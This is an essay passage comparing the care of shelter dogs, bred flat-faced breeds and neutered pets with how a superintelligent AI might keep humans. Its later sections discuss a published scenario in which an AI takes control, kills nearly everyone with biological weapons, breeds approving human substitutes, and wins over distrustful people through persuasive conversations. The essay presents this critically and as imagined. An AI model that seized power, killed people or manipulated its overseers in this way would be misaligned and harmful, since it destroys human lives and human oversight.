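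Comparisons of this kind are easy to get wrong because shelters calculate their success in different ways. In 2025 Caddo Parish, Louisiana, had a live release rate (the share of outcomes in which the animal left alive) of 73%, according to its *Shelter Statistics*. Miami-Dade County's *Annual Animal Statistics & Live Release Formulas 2025* (2026) gives three rates for the Florida county, and the one that matches Caddo's method is 92.9%. Both rates leave out animals that died or went missing in care and sick animals that staff killed at their owners' request.

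On this measure, an animal was nearly four times as likely to be killed in Caddo as in Miami-Dade. But much of the gap depends on whether the formula includes "returns to field", which made up more than half of Miami-Dade's live outcomes. Nearly all of these were free-roaming cats that the county put back where they lived. Caddo also released animals after neutering them, but they made up a smaller share of its total. The table shows both rates, recalculated from the published counts.

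| Share of animals with a live outcome, 2025 | Caddo Parish | Miami-Dade County |
|---|---|---|
| Matching published formula | 72.7% | 92.9% |
| With killings at owners' request included | 70.6% | 85.8% |
| With releases and returns to field left out | 65.2% | 84.9% |
| With both changes | 62.8% | 72.3% |

Miami-Dade still does better, but the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than 10. One of the two places may also receive more dogs that are injured or that bite. Caddo killed 665 dogs for behaviour or aggression, 608 for illness or injury and 65 because it had run out of room. Lack of room may also have influenced some of the other decisions, if staff gave up sooner on a difficult dog because another needed the kennel.

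If two equally devoted owners in different counties fell ill and gave up similar dogs, the dogs could have quite different chances of survival because of where their owners lived, which a dog cannot choose.

### Killing at the owner's request

These formulas leave out the deaths of many pets. Staff at Miami-Dade County's shelter killed 2,089 dogs in 2025, 1,710 of them at their owners' request. Including those 1,710 deaths lowers the proportion of dogs that left alive from 94% to 73%. The San Diego Humane Society (2025) reported 6,589 killings in its last financial year but counted only 2,578 towards its live release rate of 91%. It left out owner-requested killings of animals that were not healthy, and killings of free-roaming cats.

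There is a good reason to treat these deaths separately. Miami-Dade describes the procedure as a service like the one private vets provide, and classes all these animals as unhealthy and untreatable. Many owners who ask for it are probably trying to spare an old or dying animal further pain. A shelter that had to count these pets as failures might turn them away. But an outsider who sees only the published rate cannot tell how many of the animals were dying and how many had become too difficult or expensive to keep.

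Some evidence suggests that the second group is not small. Danish owners who gave dogs to a shelter mostly cited their own circumstances. Jensen and colleagues contrast this with three Danish studies of owners who had a vet kill their dog. Those owners cited behaviour, especially aggression, three to four times as often as their own situation. The No Kill Advocacy Center's *The Do No Harm Act* quotes a study in which shelter staff examined dogs that owners had brought in to be killed. Staff judged that 36.9% had medical or behavioural problems that could be resolved, and could be offered for adoption instead. The centre is campaigning for a ban on killing healthy or treatable pets, and other shelters may see a different mix, but the finding shows that owners are sometimes wrong to believe nothing more can be done.

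Cost is harder to trace as a cause of death. A treatable illness becomes fatal if the owner cannot pay for treatment and nobody else will. The vet may then record only the illness, even though the dog would have lived with a richer owner.

In some places other people can refuse an owner's request for euthanasia. Owners in Orange County, California, must prove that the animal is suffering or is dangerous to the public, according to OC Animal Care's *Shelter Animals Count National Shelter Statistics Project Data Matrix* (2026). In a case published by the University of Copenhagen (2023), a vet refused to kill a young cat because, a technician explained, more could be done for it. The people who had brought the cat in left distraught, and the person describing the case doubted that the vet knew its full history. Such a refusal protects an animal from a hasty owner, but it does not give the animal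 a home or pay for its care, and the owner can try another vet.

People generally find the euthanasia of pets much less controversial than that of humans. Cholbi (2017), in *The Euthanasia of Companion Animals*, argues that the ethics of one should not be modelled on the other. An obvious difference is that a competent adult can ask to die or refuse, whereas a dog's owner has to decide for it. The owner may also be paying for the dog's treatment and losing sleep because of its barking, which creates a conflict of interest even when the owner decides well.

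### Palmer on killing healthy animals

The philosopher Clare Palmer, in *Killing Animals in Animal Shelters* (2006), considers three approaches to whether staff at a full shelter may kill a healthy dog that nobody wants. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on overall welfare, can accept the killing if it is painless. Under Tom Regan's theory of animal rights, the killing is wrong because even a painless death harms the dog by taking away all its future satisfactions. Palmer recommends a relational approach, which gives weight to both people's duty to care for domesticated animals that depend on them and the independence of feral cats and dogs.

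The first two approaches both have trouble with a full shelter. A utilitarian can point out that killing one dog frees a kennel for another, but the same reasoning might let an owner kill a healthy old dog and replace it with a puppy every few years, as long as the puppy was equally happy and the old dog felt nothing. Regan's view rules this out, but a full shelter that never kills may have to turn away dogs that then starve or get run over.

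The relational approach explains why the right treatment for one animal can be wrong for another. Returning a feral cat to the alley where it has lived for years may respect its independence, but leaving a lapdog there would be abandonment, because people have made it depend on them. The approach also suggests that shelter workers who kill healthy dogs for lack of space are often less to blame than the people who bred, bought or gave up the dogs. Those people took on a duty to the dogs and left the workers to deal with the consequences.

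If Palmer is right, a keeper who makes others dependent owes them more than a painless death. The same would apply at least as strongly to an AI that had made humans unable to live without it. But the dog in the full shelter is also owed care, and it is still euthanized if nobody provides it.

### Care that rests on goodwill

Much of this evidence could encourage someone who trusts keepers. In the survey by Weiss and colleagues, 94% of owners had not rehomed a pet in five years. Giving up a pet is clearly the exception, and most owners probably keep their animals for life. The survey could not establish that they do, because five years is shorter than the lives of most dogs and cats, and because the researchers mainly called landlines, while people who had rehomed a pet were easier to find on mobile phones.

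The long fall in shelter deaths is even better evidence. Dogs and cats cannot vote, sue or strike, yet people built clinics, changed local laws and took in millions of animals that others had given up. Care can evidently improve a great deal even when those who receive it have no power to demand it.

The animals were powerless, but no single owner had all the power over them. Campaigners could press a city to change its policy, and a vet could refuse to kill a young cat. Most importantly, a dog that lost its home could find another among millions of households, and 4.2 million American dogs and cats were adopted in 2025. Humans under a single superintelligence would have nobody to adopt them if it stopped caring, and they would be as dependent on luck as Sparrow says.

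Some reasons people give up pets, such as allergies or moving to a flat that bans them, would not apply to an AI, but others might. An AI's resources could become scarce, or it could find a more important use for them. Kept humans could also be difficult. Owners and shelters often lose patience with an animal that bites. An AI might see a person who resisted being kept in much the same way, and it would then have the least goodwill towards the people who most wanted to be free.

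None of this evidence shows how likely an AI's care would be to fail, and even for pets it has a large gap. To fill it, researchers would need to follow the same animals from the day they entered a home until they died, including those that vets killed at an owner's request, and measure the owner's attachment before anything went wrong. They could also offer help with vets' bills or rental deposits to a random half of the owners who were about to give up a pet. If far more of that half kept their animals, cost would be a real cause of relinquishment, while equal rates in both halves would suggest that owners were using money as an excuse.

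## Whether a keeper leaves the kept as they are: breeding and neutering

An owner who keeps a dog for life may have chosen it for a face that makes breathing hard. Few pet dogs have bodies that people have left unaltered, since breeders chose the shape of many and vets have neutered many. Tuan's example of the goldfish suggests that keepers reshape the creatures they love to please themselves. Dogs are a good test of this because kennel clubs publish standards for breeders, and vets and insurers keep records of how the dogs fare.

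### How breeders shape a breed

People domesticated dogs roughly 16,000 years ago, but most modern breeds are less than 200 years old. A breed usually begins with a few founding dogs, and a kennel club then publishes a breed standard, a description of the ideal dog. Show judges give prizes to the dogs that come closest to it. Breeders want puppies from the winners, so winners leave far more descendants than other dogs. If judges like a short muzzle, the breed's average muzzle can get a little shorter each generation without anyone planning how short it will end up.

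*Using the law to address harmful conformation in dogs* (2023) attributes the taste for dogs with exaggerated bodies largely to standards that the British Kennel Club, breed clubs and judges have created and enforced for a century or more. Celebrities and social media now reinforce that taste. English bulldogs could once bring down a bull, but today even the healthiest tolerate less exercise than other dogs.

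Pedigree rules add a separate problem, inbreeding. A club with a closed studbook registers a puppy only if both its parents are registered, so no new genes can enter the breed. Breeders also use the same popular males again and again, and after some generations nearly every available mate is a relative.

Geneticists measure how inbred a dog is with the coefficient of inbreeding, *F*. A dog has two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and *F* is the probability that both descend from the same copy in a shared ancestor. Suppose a brother and sister mate. Their parents had four copies of a given gene between them. The brother is equally likely to pass on any of the four, and so is the sister, so the chance that they pass on the same one is 1 in 4. Their puppies therefore have an *F* of 0.25. The offspring of half-siblings have an *F* of 0.125, and those of first cousins 0.0625. A high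 *F* is dangerous because many faulty genes do harm only when an animal has two copies of them.

Bannasch, Famula and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of inbreeding, body size and morphology on health*, estimated the inbreeding coefficient (*F*) for 227 breeds from DNA tests on 49,378 dogs. The average was 0.249, almost exactly that of the offspring of a brother and sister. Only 12 breeds were below 0.10, most of them recent crosses or landraces (local types that developed without strict pedigree rules).

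They then matched 162 of the breeds to insurance records, mostly from Sweden, of non-routine veterinary care. Breeds with an *F* above 0.25 needed such care 29% more often than mixed-breed dogs, while the least inbred breeds needed it only 1% more often. Inbreeding probably explains only part of this gap. When Bannasch and colleagues left out flat-faced breeds and allowed for body weight, raising *F* from zero to 0.40 increased predicted care for a 30 kg dog by about 10%. Size made a bigger difference, since a 60 kg dog needed 37% more care than an equally inbred 5 kg dog.

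Border terriers and collies are exceptions, because they are highly inbred but fairly healthy, perhaps because their most harmful genes have already died out. The comparison used averages for whole breeds, so it cannot show what inbreeding does to a particular dog. But it suggests that people could have recognisable breeds without so much inbreeding. The Danish-Swedish farmdog, for example, has a consistent type and a low *F*.

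### What a flat face does to a dog

Breeders have given pugs, bulldogs and other flat-faced (brachycephalic) dogs short, broad skulls. The bones of the muzzle are much shorter, but the soft tissue inside has not shrunk to match, so it crowds the nose, through which dogs normally breathe. The nostrils are often narrow too. A soft palate that is too long and thick can partly block the throat, and the windpipe may also be too narrow. The dog has to work harder to breathe, and over time this effort can cause parts of the airway to collapse, which makes breathing harder still.

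Vets call the condition brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS). The Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2023-1901-A* (2023), a judgment on dog breeding, lists most of these obstructions and notes that dogs with similar proportions can suffer very differently. The condition also makes heat dangerous, because affected dogs cannot pant well enough to cool themselves. Some sleep sitting up or with a toy in their mouths, which helps keep the airway open.

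RSPCA Australia reproduces results from a study of pets that British owners and breeders volunteered. Moderate or severe BOAS affected 60% of the pugs, 46% of the French bulldogs and 40% of the bulldogs. None of the 28 longer-faced dogs in a comparison group had it at all. Owners who volunteer a dog may be unusually worried or proud, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the groups is very large.

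Flat-faced dogs also die younger. *Longevity of companion dog breeds* (McMillan, Bielby and colleagues, 2024) combined records of 584,734 British dogs, of which 284,734 had died. The records came from 18 sources, including vets, insurers, breed registries and rehoming charities. Among purebreds, the median lifespan was 11.2 years for flat-faced dogs, 12.8 for dogs with medium-length faces and 12.1 for those with long faces. Bulldogs and French bulldogs both had a median of 9.8 years.

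*Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs* gives French bulldogs a life expectancy of only 4.5 years at birth. This figure is probably too low. The breed became popular recently, so few French bulldogs have had time to grow old, and those that have already died disproportionately died young. McMillan and colleagues reduced this problem by including dogs that were still alive.

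Purebred dogs in the study had a median lifespan of 12.7 years, slightly longer than the 12.0 years for crossbreeds, so the results do not show that pedigree breeding always shortens lives. Lancashire heelers, a pedigree breed, had a median of 15.4 years. The shortest lifespans were concentrated in particular types, such as mastiffs and bulldogs. People can therefore use their power over breeding well or badly, and the harm depends heavily on which features they choose.

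### Why affection does not stop it

These results are relevant to loving keepers because owners generally value flat-faced dogs as more than ornaments. *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship* (Packer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2019) found very strong attachment among 2,168 owners of pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average score for emotional closeness to the dog was between 4.25 and 4.33 for each breed.

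The owners answered questions about how often their dogs snored, panted or struggled for breath. Based on these answers, 39.1% of the dogs had signs of significant airway disease, but only 17.9% of owners said their dog had a breathing problem. About a fifth of the dogs had already had surgery for problems linked to their body shape, although half were about two or younger. Even so, 71% of owners rated their dog's health as very good or the best possible, and only 7% thought their dog less healthy than average for its breed.

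An earlier study that Packer and colleagues cite found that owners often dismissed such signs as "normal for the breed". This reassures owners because they are comparing their dog with others that cannot breathe properly either. Owners may also find a symptom endearing, such as sleeping with a toy in the mouth, if they do not know that the toy may be helping the dog to breathe.

Packer and colleagues recruited owners of flat-faced dogs through online breed groups and did not survey owners of other dogs, so they cannot show that owners of flat-faced dogs are unusually unrealistic. Still, lack of information is unlikely to fully explain these owners' views. In interviews with owners in German-speaking countries, where vets and charities have campaigned about the risks for years, *Why Are You Keeping a Brachycephalic Dog?* found that people knew about the risks but thought their own dogs were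 exceptions. Some credited a responsible breeder, and others said their dog breathed normally at rest.

Affection helps individual dogs. Packer and colleagues cite evidence that closely attached owners visit the vet more often and follow advice whatever it costs. But attachment to one bulldog can also create demand for more. In a Danish study they cite, French bulldog owners were more attached to their dogs than cairn terrier owners. Nearly a third of the French bulldog owners planned to get another dog of the same breed, a higher proportion than for any of the other three small breeds studied. An owner may therefore pay for an operation to widen one dog's nostrils and later pay a breeder for another dog that needs the same operation.

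Part of the appeal is probably the baby-like face that Lorenz described, but the short muzzle that helps create it also obstructs a pug's breathing. *A solution right under our nose?* compared pugs with their crosses. About 43% of pug owners said that their dog had a problem in the heat, against 6% of those with a cross between a pug and a Jack Russell terrier and 12.5% of those with a cross between a pug and a beagle. Owners of the crosses had about as good a relationship with their dogs as pug owners did, so much of the pug's suffering does not make it a better companion.

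Dogs' eyebrows once seemed to be further evidence that people had shaped dogs to appeal to them. *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* reported dissections of four grey wolves and six dogs. The dogs routinely had a muscle that raises the inner eyebrow, producing "puppy dog eyes", while the wolves usually had only a few scattered fibres in its place. The expression makes the eyes look larger and sadder, so people might have favoured dogs that could make it, probably without realising.

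That explanation now looks doubtful. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too*, found that the muscle is well developed in coyotes, which nobody bred for their looks. Sexton, Diogo and colleagues (2024), in *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids*, concluded that such muscles do not seem unique to dogs. The ancestors of dogs and wolves may have had the muscle, and grey wolves may have lost it later. People could still have helped to preserve it in dogs, but the difference between dogs and wolves no longer shows that people created it. Flat faces are much better evidence of people breeding animals for their looks, because breed standards and show results record that selection.

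### Who is harmed when a breeder makes a bulldog

*Does breeding a bulldog harm it?* (Palmer, 2012) explains why it is hard to defend the seemingly obvious claim that breeding a bulldog that will struggle to breathe harms her. Normally, to harm someone is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the breeder had chosen healthier parents, a different dog would have been born and this bulldog would never have existed. As long as her life has more good in it than bad, it is not clear that breeding her harmed her.

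Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Derek Parfit was the first to explore it in detail. In a human version, a woman has a temporary illness that would probably leave any child she conceived now with an incurable disability. If she waited three months, she could expect a healthy child, but a different one. She does not wait, and her child has a life worth living. That child could not have had a better life, yet most people think she did something wrong.

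Palmer considers five ways to explain what is wrong in the bulldog's case:

- *Other people suffer.* A sick child may take time and money from its siblings. Breeders and owners mostly benefit from a bulldog, however, or they would not breed or buy one.
- *The breeder wrongs whichever dog fills the place.* A couple can leave their car to their fourth child before knowing who that will be, so perhaps a breeder can owe something to "the next puppy". But people who want a flat face will fill the place with a flat-faced dog, and each such dog could still say only that it would otherwise not have existed.
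- *Harm does not require a better alternative.* The philosopher Elizabeth Harman holds that causing pain, disease or deformity is harmful even if the victim could not have existed without it. She compares the victim's condition with the healthy state for its species. Palmer objects that dogs have no clear normal lifespan, and that if breeders made short-lived dogs common enough, an early death would count as normal.
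- *The world contains more suffering than it needed to.* On this impersonal view, a breeder who could produce a healthy dog should do so, even though no particular dog is worse off if he does not.
- *The breeder shows a bad attitude.* Designing an animal for one's own taste may be arrogant. But a defender can ask what makes it arrogant if the animal loses nothing.

Palmer finds the impersonal view the most promising, but it has uncomfortable results. She imagines a breeder whose dogs die of an untreatable disease at about two years old. The breeder sells them to parents whose children soon lose interest in pets. These parents would not take a longer-lived dog, so the only alternative is no dog. If the dogs' short lives are good, the impersonal view supports breeding them. It may also imply that people should fill the world with animals whose lives are barely worth living, as long as each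 adds a little to the total good.

These difficulties matter less for real bulldogs, because breeders can produce healthier dogs, and the pug crosses suggest that people would love them just as much. The impersonal view is therefore enough to condemn much flat-faced breeding, even if it is wrong about the two-year dogs. Palmer herself still thinks it wrong to breed unhealthy dogs when healthy ones are possible, and she takes the problem to show that the theory is incomplete.

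The owners in Packer's study illustrate a weakness in Harman's view. Once breathing trouble is common in a breed, people compare each animal with its breed and no longer see the trouble as a defect. A keeper who changed a population slowly enough could always say that each generation was normal compared with the one before.

The non-identity problem also protects breeders only from complaints about what an animal is born with. *Animal Agriculture and the Non-Identity Problem* (2018) distinguishes between a misfortune present from the start of a creature's existence and harm that someone does to it later. An owner who delays treatment because snoring is normal for bulldogs makes an existing dog worse off.

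### Neutering

A vet who neuters a dog also changes an animal that already exists, so some of the harms and benefits fall on that same animal. Farmers have castrated livestock since ancient times, but neutering became a routine part of keeping dogs only a few decades ago (Hart and Hart, 2021, *An Ancient Practice but a New Paradigm*). Six months became the standard age in the United States. Neutering in the first year is now routine there and in much of Europe (Hart, Hart and colleagues, 2020, *Assisting Decision-Making on Age of Neutering for 35 Breeds of Dogs*). Of the young, mostly British dogs in Packer's survey, 58% were already neutered.

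Norway is an exception. Its Animal Welfare Act restricts surgery on healthy animals, and vets there do not routinely neuter dogs.

The main argument for neutering concerns its effect on other animals. Dogs and cats cannot choose to have fewer offspring, and when homes are scarce, some of those offspring will die in shelters or on the streets. Rowan and Kartal count neutering among the likely causes of the long fall in American shelter deaths. Neutering can also benefit the animal itself. In females, it prevents pregnancy and removes the risk of most serious womb infections, and an owner who isn't worried about a litter may let a dog mix more freely with other dogs.

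The case for routine neutering is weaker where owners reliably keep their dogs from mating. Norway's practice suggests that dogs can live as pets without routine surgery, but the same approach may not work where there are many strays and full shelters.

Neutering also carries medical risks, which vary greatly with the dog's size and breed. Hart and colleagues used records from a veterinary hospital at the University of California, Davis, to compare how often three joint disorders (hip dysplasia, elbow dysplasia and tears of a knee ligament) and several cancers occurred in dogs neutered at different ages and in unneutered dogs. Small breeds generally showed little effect, whereas earlier work on golden retrievers, Labradors and German shepherds had linked neutering before the age of one to a higher risk of joint disorders.

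Hart, Hart and colleagues (2020) found in *Assisting Decision-Making on Age of Neutering for Mixed Breed Dogs* that size mattered in the same way for dogs of mixed ancestry. Among those weighing 20 kg or more, dogs neutered before one year commonly had about three times the rate of joint disorders of intact dogs, according to a summary in *Effective options regarding spay or neuter of dogs*. A likely reason is that sex hormones help to end the growth of the long bones, so a large dog neutered early may grow differently. The data come from hospital records, not a randomised trial, and owners who neuter their dogs may differ from those who do not. For most of the 35 breeds, according to the same summary, owners can choose a neutering age that does not increase the risk of these disorders.

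A vet can also sterilise a dog without removing the ovaries or testicles, which produce its sex hormones. Such operations seldom appear in the hospital records used in *Assisting decision-making on age of neutering for German Short/Wirehaired Pointer, Mastiff, Newfoundland*. Habit and vets' training probably explain much of this. But conventional neutering also ends a female's heats and can reduce a male's roaming, both of which mainly inconvenience the owner. The usual operation thus serves the dog, other dogs and the owner, so an owner who chooses it rarely has to decide whose interests come first.

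### Legal limits on breeding

Norwegian law also restricts breeding. Under Section 25 of the Animal Welfare Act, breeding should produce robust, healthy animals that function well, according to Eurogroup for Animals' *Landmark ruling against unethical dog breeding in Norway*. An animal protection society sued the Norwegian Kennel Club, two breed clubs and six breeders under this section over the breeding of English bulldogs and Cavalier King Charles spaniels.

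Nearly all cavaliers have a skull that is too small for the brain, which can cause severe pain. Some also develop fluid-filled cavities in the spinal cord. In 2022 the Oslo District Court ruled that breeding cavaliers and bulldogs was unlawful. The Court of Appeal agreed about cavaliers because it accepted that 15% of them had painful symptoms of these conditions. It allowed bulldog breeding, since vets can grade a dog's breathing with an exercise test and breeders can avoid matings likely to produce badly affected puppies.

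On 10 October 2023 the Supreme Court of Norway reached the same result, ruling that breeding cavaliers breaks the law but that breeding bulldogs under a specific programme does not (*Breeding of the Cavalier King Charles spaniel is a violation*, 2023). The ruling has had less practical effect than one might expect. In *English Bulldogs can still be bred*, the Norwegian Kennel Club says that its existing health tests already met the court's requirements for bulldogs, so organised breeders would not have to change anything. A year after the judgment, Animal Protection Norway, which had brought the case, complained that people were still breeding cavaliers (*Illegal dog breeding continues one year after Supreme Court verdict*, 2024).

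The European Union has now made its own rules for dogs and cats. The European Parliament voted for them by 558 to 35 on 28 April 2026 (*Welfare of dogs and cats and their traceability*, 2026), and the Council, which represents the member states, approved them in May. Gavinelli (2026), in *new EU rules on the welfare and traceability of dogs and cats*, calls the regulation the first EU law on the welfare of these animals. It will apply two years after it enters into force, except for some parts that will apply after three, five or ten years.

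EEAS's summary of the earlier agreement, *Council and Parliament reach a provisional deal*, lists the main limits on breeding. Breeders should not use animals with extreme traits if there is a high risk of harm to the animals or their offspring. Females that have had two caesareans may not have further litters, and animals with extreme body shapes may not take part in shows. The show ban could matter most because it would stop judges from rewarding the features that cause the harm. Its effect will depend on how officials define "extreme", and defining it is difficult when owners and breeders have grown used to flat faces.

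Courts and lawmakers have restricted breeding without having to solve the non-identity problem. The Norwegian law lets a court condemn a breeding practice without finding a particular dog that it made worse off. But these limits came long after breeders had changed the dogs, and they all came from people outside the home. A superintelligence that nobody could overrule would face no such limits.

### Humans as corgis

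AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, describes an AI that reshapes humans much as breeders reshaped wolves. In one of its endings, American and Chinese companies race to build more capable AIs, and a system called Consensus-1 gains control. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are an obstacle to its expansion, and drones kill the survivors. Afterwards the Earth contains "bioengineered human-like creatures (to humans what corgis are to wolves)". They sit all day in places like offices, looking at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything, because their approval satisfies some of the AI's drives.

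This scenario is imagined and isn't evidence of what an AI would do. It also isn't really about humans as pets, since the AI has killed the humans and made substitutes. The comparison with corgis still captures how breeding can exaggerate what a keeper likes. A pug exaggerates the baby-like face that people respond to, at the expense of the rest of the dog. The creatures in the scenario exaggerate human approval, which the AI likes, but they have lost the ability to disapprove, which is what makes a person's approval worth having.

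It is also hard to say that the AI harms these creatures by making them, since they may be happy and none of them could have existed as an ordinary human. The people it killed have a much simpler complaint, because they were alive and lost everything.

One way an AI could change the humans it kept is by controlling who has children. Affectionate owners routinely control whether their pets breed, often for good reasons. The best reason is that animals cannot limit their own numbers. An AI could not use that reason to justify sterilising humans as owners neuter dogs, because people can use contraception and decide together how many children they can support.

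A keeper can also control inherited traits. Flat-faced dogs show that affection does little to restrain this power, particularly when the changes are gradual and the keeper likes the result. But people's taste for baby-like faces comes from their own evolution, so these dogs don't show that an AI would want to use the same power. Ordinary breeding of humans would also be slow. If dogs breed about every four years, the 200 years that produced most modern breeds contain around 50 generations, and 50 human generations would take well over a thousand years. An AI able to engineer embryos could work faster, and it might make a larger change in one step than any breeder could.

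An AI might also change what living people want, but pets provide very little evidence about this. An owner can train a dog not to jump on visitors, and neutering can weaken some of its urges, but nobody can persuade a grown dog to want a different kind of life. In AI 2027, an earlier AI called Agent-5 wins over many of the people who distrust it by having long conversations with them, in which they find it lovable and wise. It doesn't need to control their genes or their children to do this. Research on how people influence one another would be a much better guide to this power than the relationship between an owner and a dog.

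## Whether good care makes up for lost choice: evidence from animals and people

Even an owner who does not alter a dog's body decides when the dog eats, where it goes and whom it meets. Cochrane objects to such control only when it harms the animal, so his defence of pet keeping depends partly on how well animals do when they have little choice. Studies of people in care homes raise the same question about kept humans.

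### Confinement and life on the street

A cat that lives indoors has a few rooms to explore and nothing to hunt. A dog may spend the working day alone and then go out on a lead at its owner's pace, and in places such as Tennessee many dogs are not walked at all. Some dogs bark, chew the furniture or soil the floor when their owners leave. Vets call this separation-related behaviour, and it can be a sign of distress. Owners also control their pets' food and exercise, and pets that eat plenty and move little tend to gain weight.

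Owners accept these drawbacks largely for safety. No car can hit a cat that stays indoors, and a dog on a lead cannot easily run into the road or bite a stranger. Dogs without owners give some idea of what can happen when nobody confines them.

Paul, Sen Majumder and colleagues (2016), in *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans*, followed 364 pups from 95 litters in West Bengal, India. They walked the streets of seven areas, recognised each pup by its coat and tracked it until it was seven months old, disappeared or died. Only 19% of the pups were still there at seven months. Natural causes such as disease accounted for 32% of the losses and human influence for 63%, or about half of all the pups in the study. People poisoned pups, beat them, ran them over or took them away.

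These figures overstate how many pups died. Paul and colleagues counted a pup as dead if someone took it. They observed that most such pups were later abandoned and starved, but some became pets. From the fifth month, 70–80% of the losses were young dogs that had gone missing, many of which may have moved elsewhere. Even so, street dogs clearly live short lives. *Technology for Improving Street Dog Welfare and Capturing Data in Digital Format* cites Indian studies in which 18% of pups survived a year and neutered females lived 3.8 years on average. British crossbreeds typically live about three times as long.

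Confinement explains only part of that gap, because British pets also get regular meals, vaccines and treatment when they are ill. The Indian figures cover dogs with liberty but little care, so we can learn little from them about how much a dog with both, like Schmidt's Tommy, would lose by staying at home.

Street dogs are also under human power, since anyone can poison them even though nobody owns them. They still stay close to people. *Denning habits of free-ranging dogs reveal preference for human proximity* notes that, unlike their wilder relatives, they do not avoid people while raising pups. This makes sense because they live on kitchen scraps.

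Letting dogs roam freely also endangers others. *Changes in free-roaming dog population demographics and health* cites estimates of 20 million dog bites and 18,000 to 20,000 human deaths from rabies in India each year. Some limits on dogs are therefore reasonable even if they don't benefit the dogs.

### Working for food

A dog is probably better off with a strict owner than on a street in West Bengal, but it might be even better off if it could make more choices at home. Researchers have looked for signs of this by letting animals choose between free food and the same food that they have to work for, such as by pressing a lever or opening a box. Many animals work for some of their food anyway, which suggests they want something besides eating. Researchers call this contrafreeloading.

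*Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)* lists examples of animals working for food when they could have it freely, including laboratory rats and pigeons, pigs, rhesus macaques and maned wolves. In one study, captive grizzly bears spent more time opening boxes of food than eating what was freely available.

Cats are an exception. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, found that cats would rather eat food that took no effort. Dogs fall in between. *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference* reports that they were willing to work for food but did not prefer to. The difference between willingness and preference matters because researchers have measured contrafreeloading in several ways. Some record which feeder an animal approaches, some how much it eats from each,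 and others whether it will work at all while free food remains. A species can therefore work for some of its food while free food remains without favoring the feeder that requires work.

Animals that work for food when easier food is available may be seeking information rather than enjoying the work. An animal that keeps checking other sources of food will know where to go if the easy one runs out. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* describes an experiment with Mongolian gerbils that fits this explanation. The gerbils preferred food that was hard to reach when it was hidden, but took the easy food when they could see both.

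The experiments measure a taste for effort or exploration, which is different from a wish to be in charge. An owner could satisfy either taste by hiding some of a dog's dinner around the house. A cat that walks past a food puzzle to a full bowl has avoided the work but still chosen its meal, so the result doesn't show that it would be as content if someone else always chose for it.

### Dogs that look to a person for help

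Some critics of pet keeping worry that animals lose the ability to look after themselves when people do everything for them. One common experiment seems to support this. A dog learns to tip over a container to get the food underneath. After the dog has succeeded a few times, the researcher fixes the container to a board so that it cannot move. Dogs often stop trying after a while and look at a person, whereas wolves tend to keep trying.

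*The role of domestication and experience in 'looking back' towards humans* compared wolves with pet dogs, free-ranging dogs and dogs raised in the same way as the wolves. Each animal had three turns with a container it could move and then up to three minutes with one it could not. The researchers also timed how long each animal kept trying, because earlier studies had found that wolves persist longer than dogs and that persistent animals look at people less. A wolf may look at people less often simply because it is still trying to move the container.

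A dog that can't solve a task may look at a person for at least three reasons. It may have learned that people help, breeders may have favoured dogs that pay attention to people, or it may have given up and turned to the most interesting thing in the room, which is usually the person. *Why do dogs look back at the human in an impossible task?* sets out these possibilities and warns that researchers may have read too much into the look. Breeding does appear to play some part, since *Cooperative but Dependent* found that the work a dog's ancestors were bred for influenced how much it gazed at people during a difficult task.

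The test with the fixed container cannot show that dogs have lost an ability, because even a skilled animal could not move the container. Looking to a person for help is more sensible than continuing to push, as the wolf does. A box that a persistent animal could open would be a fairer test, since a dog that gave up would then lose food it could have reached.

*Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, published in June 2026, repeated the experiment in five countries. Dogs in Germany spent a larger share of their time trying to open the box than dogs elsewhere, and took longer to look at a person than dogs in Madagascar. German dogs probably live under closer control than most dogs in Madagascar, so they should have been less persistent if life as a pet taught dogs to give up. However, they may also have had more practice with toys and containers. A score for the relationship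 between dog and owner had no significant effect on whether the dog first looked at its owner or at the experimenter, or on how soon it looked.

A learned or inherited habit of turning to people therefore explains the results better than a lost ability does. The habit works well as long as someone responds, but a dog that waits for help when its owner has collapsed may be in trouble, even if it could have managed on its own.

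### Control over light, space and company

Food puzzles and fixed containers cover few of the decisions an owner makes. Some zoos, farms and laboratories give animals a say over other things. *The agency domain and behavioral interactions* describes mechanical brushes that dairy cows can use when they want grooming. It also describes dogs that learn to rest their chins on a support during a procedure. A dog can lift its chin to signal the person to stop, so its consent has some effect if the person respects the signal.

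Animals need more than a wide range of things to do. *Updating the Five Provisions* (2026) argues that a choice is genuine only if the options lead to different results. A parrot with six levers that all do nothing has no more control than a parrot with no levers. An animal may also benefit from a way out that it seldom uses, because believing it has control can affect how it copes with a threat. A rabbit might be calmer in a room with an open door even on days when it doesn't leave.

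Englund and Cronin (2023), in *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, review this research and call for clearer terms and more studies of the psychological benefits. These benefits are hard to isolate, partly because control usually comes with something else the animal wants. If a zoo gives monkeys a switch for an extra lamp and they become calmer, they may value being able to change the light, or they may just like more of it. A monkey that can leave a crowded enclosure gets extra space as well as a choice, and one that can join or avoid its neighbours may end up with better company.

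Researchers can separate the effect of light from the effect of controlling it by wiring a second lamp to the same switch and putting it in another group's enclosure. Both groups then get the same light at the same times, but only one controls it. If the group with the switch does better, control itself has probably helped. Psychologists used this arrangement in the 1960s, with electric shocks in place of lamps.

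### Learned helplessness

When Steven Maier and Martin Seligman were graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, two colleagues noticed that dogs given a series of unavoidable shocks later failed to escape from other shocks, although they only had to jump over a low barrier. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) recounts how Maier and Seligman looked for the cause.

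They used three groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group was paired with one in the first, and its shocks started and stopped with its partner's, whatever it did. The third group received no shocks. When the researchers later put all the dogs in the box with the barrier, the first and third groups learned to escape, while the second group mostly did not. The first two groups had received identical shocks, so the difference between them had to come from control.

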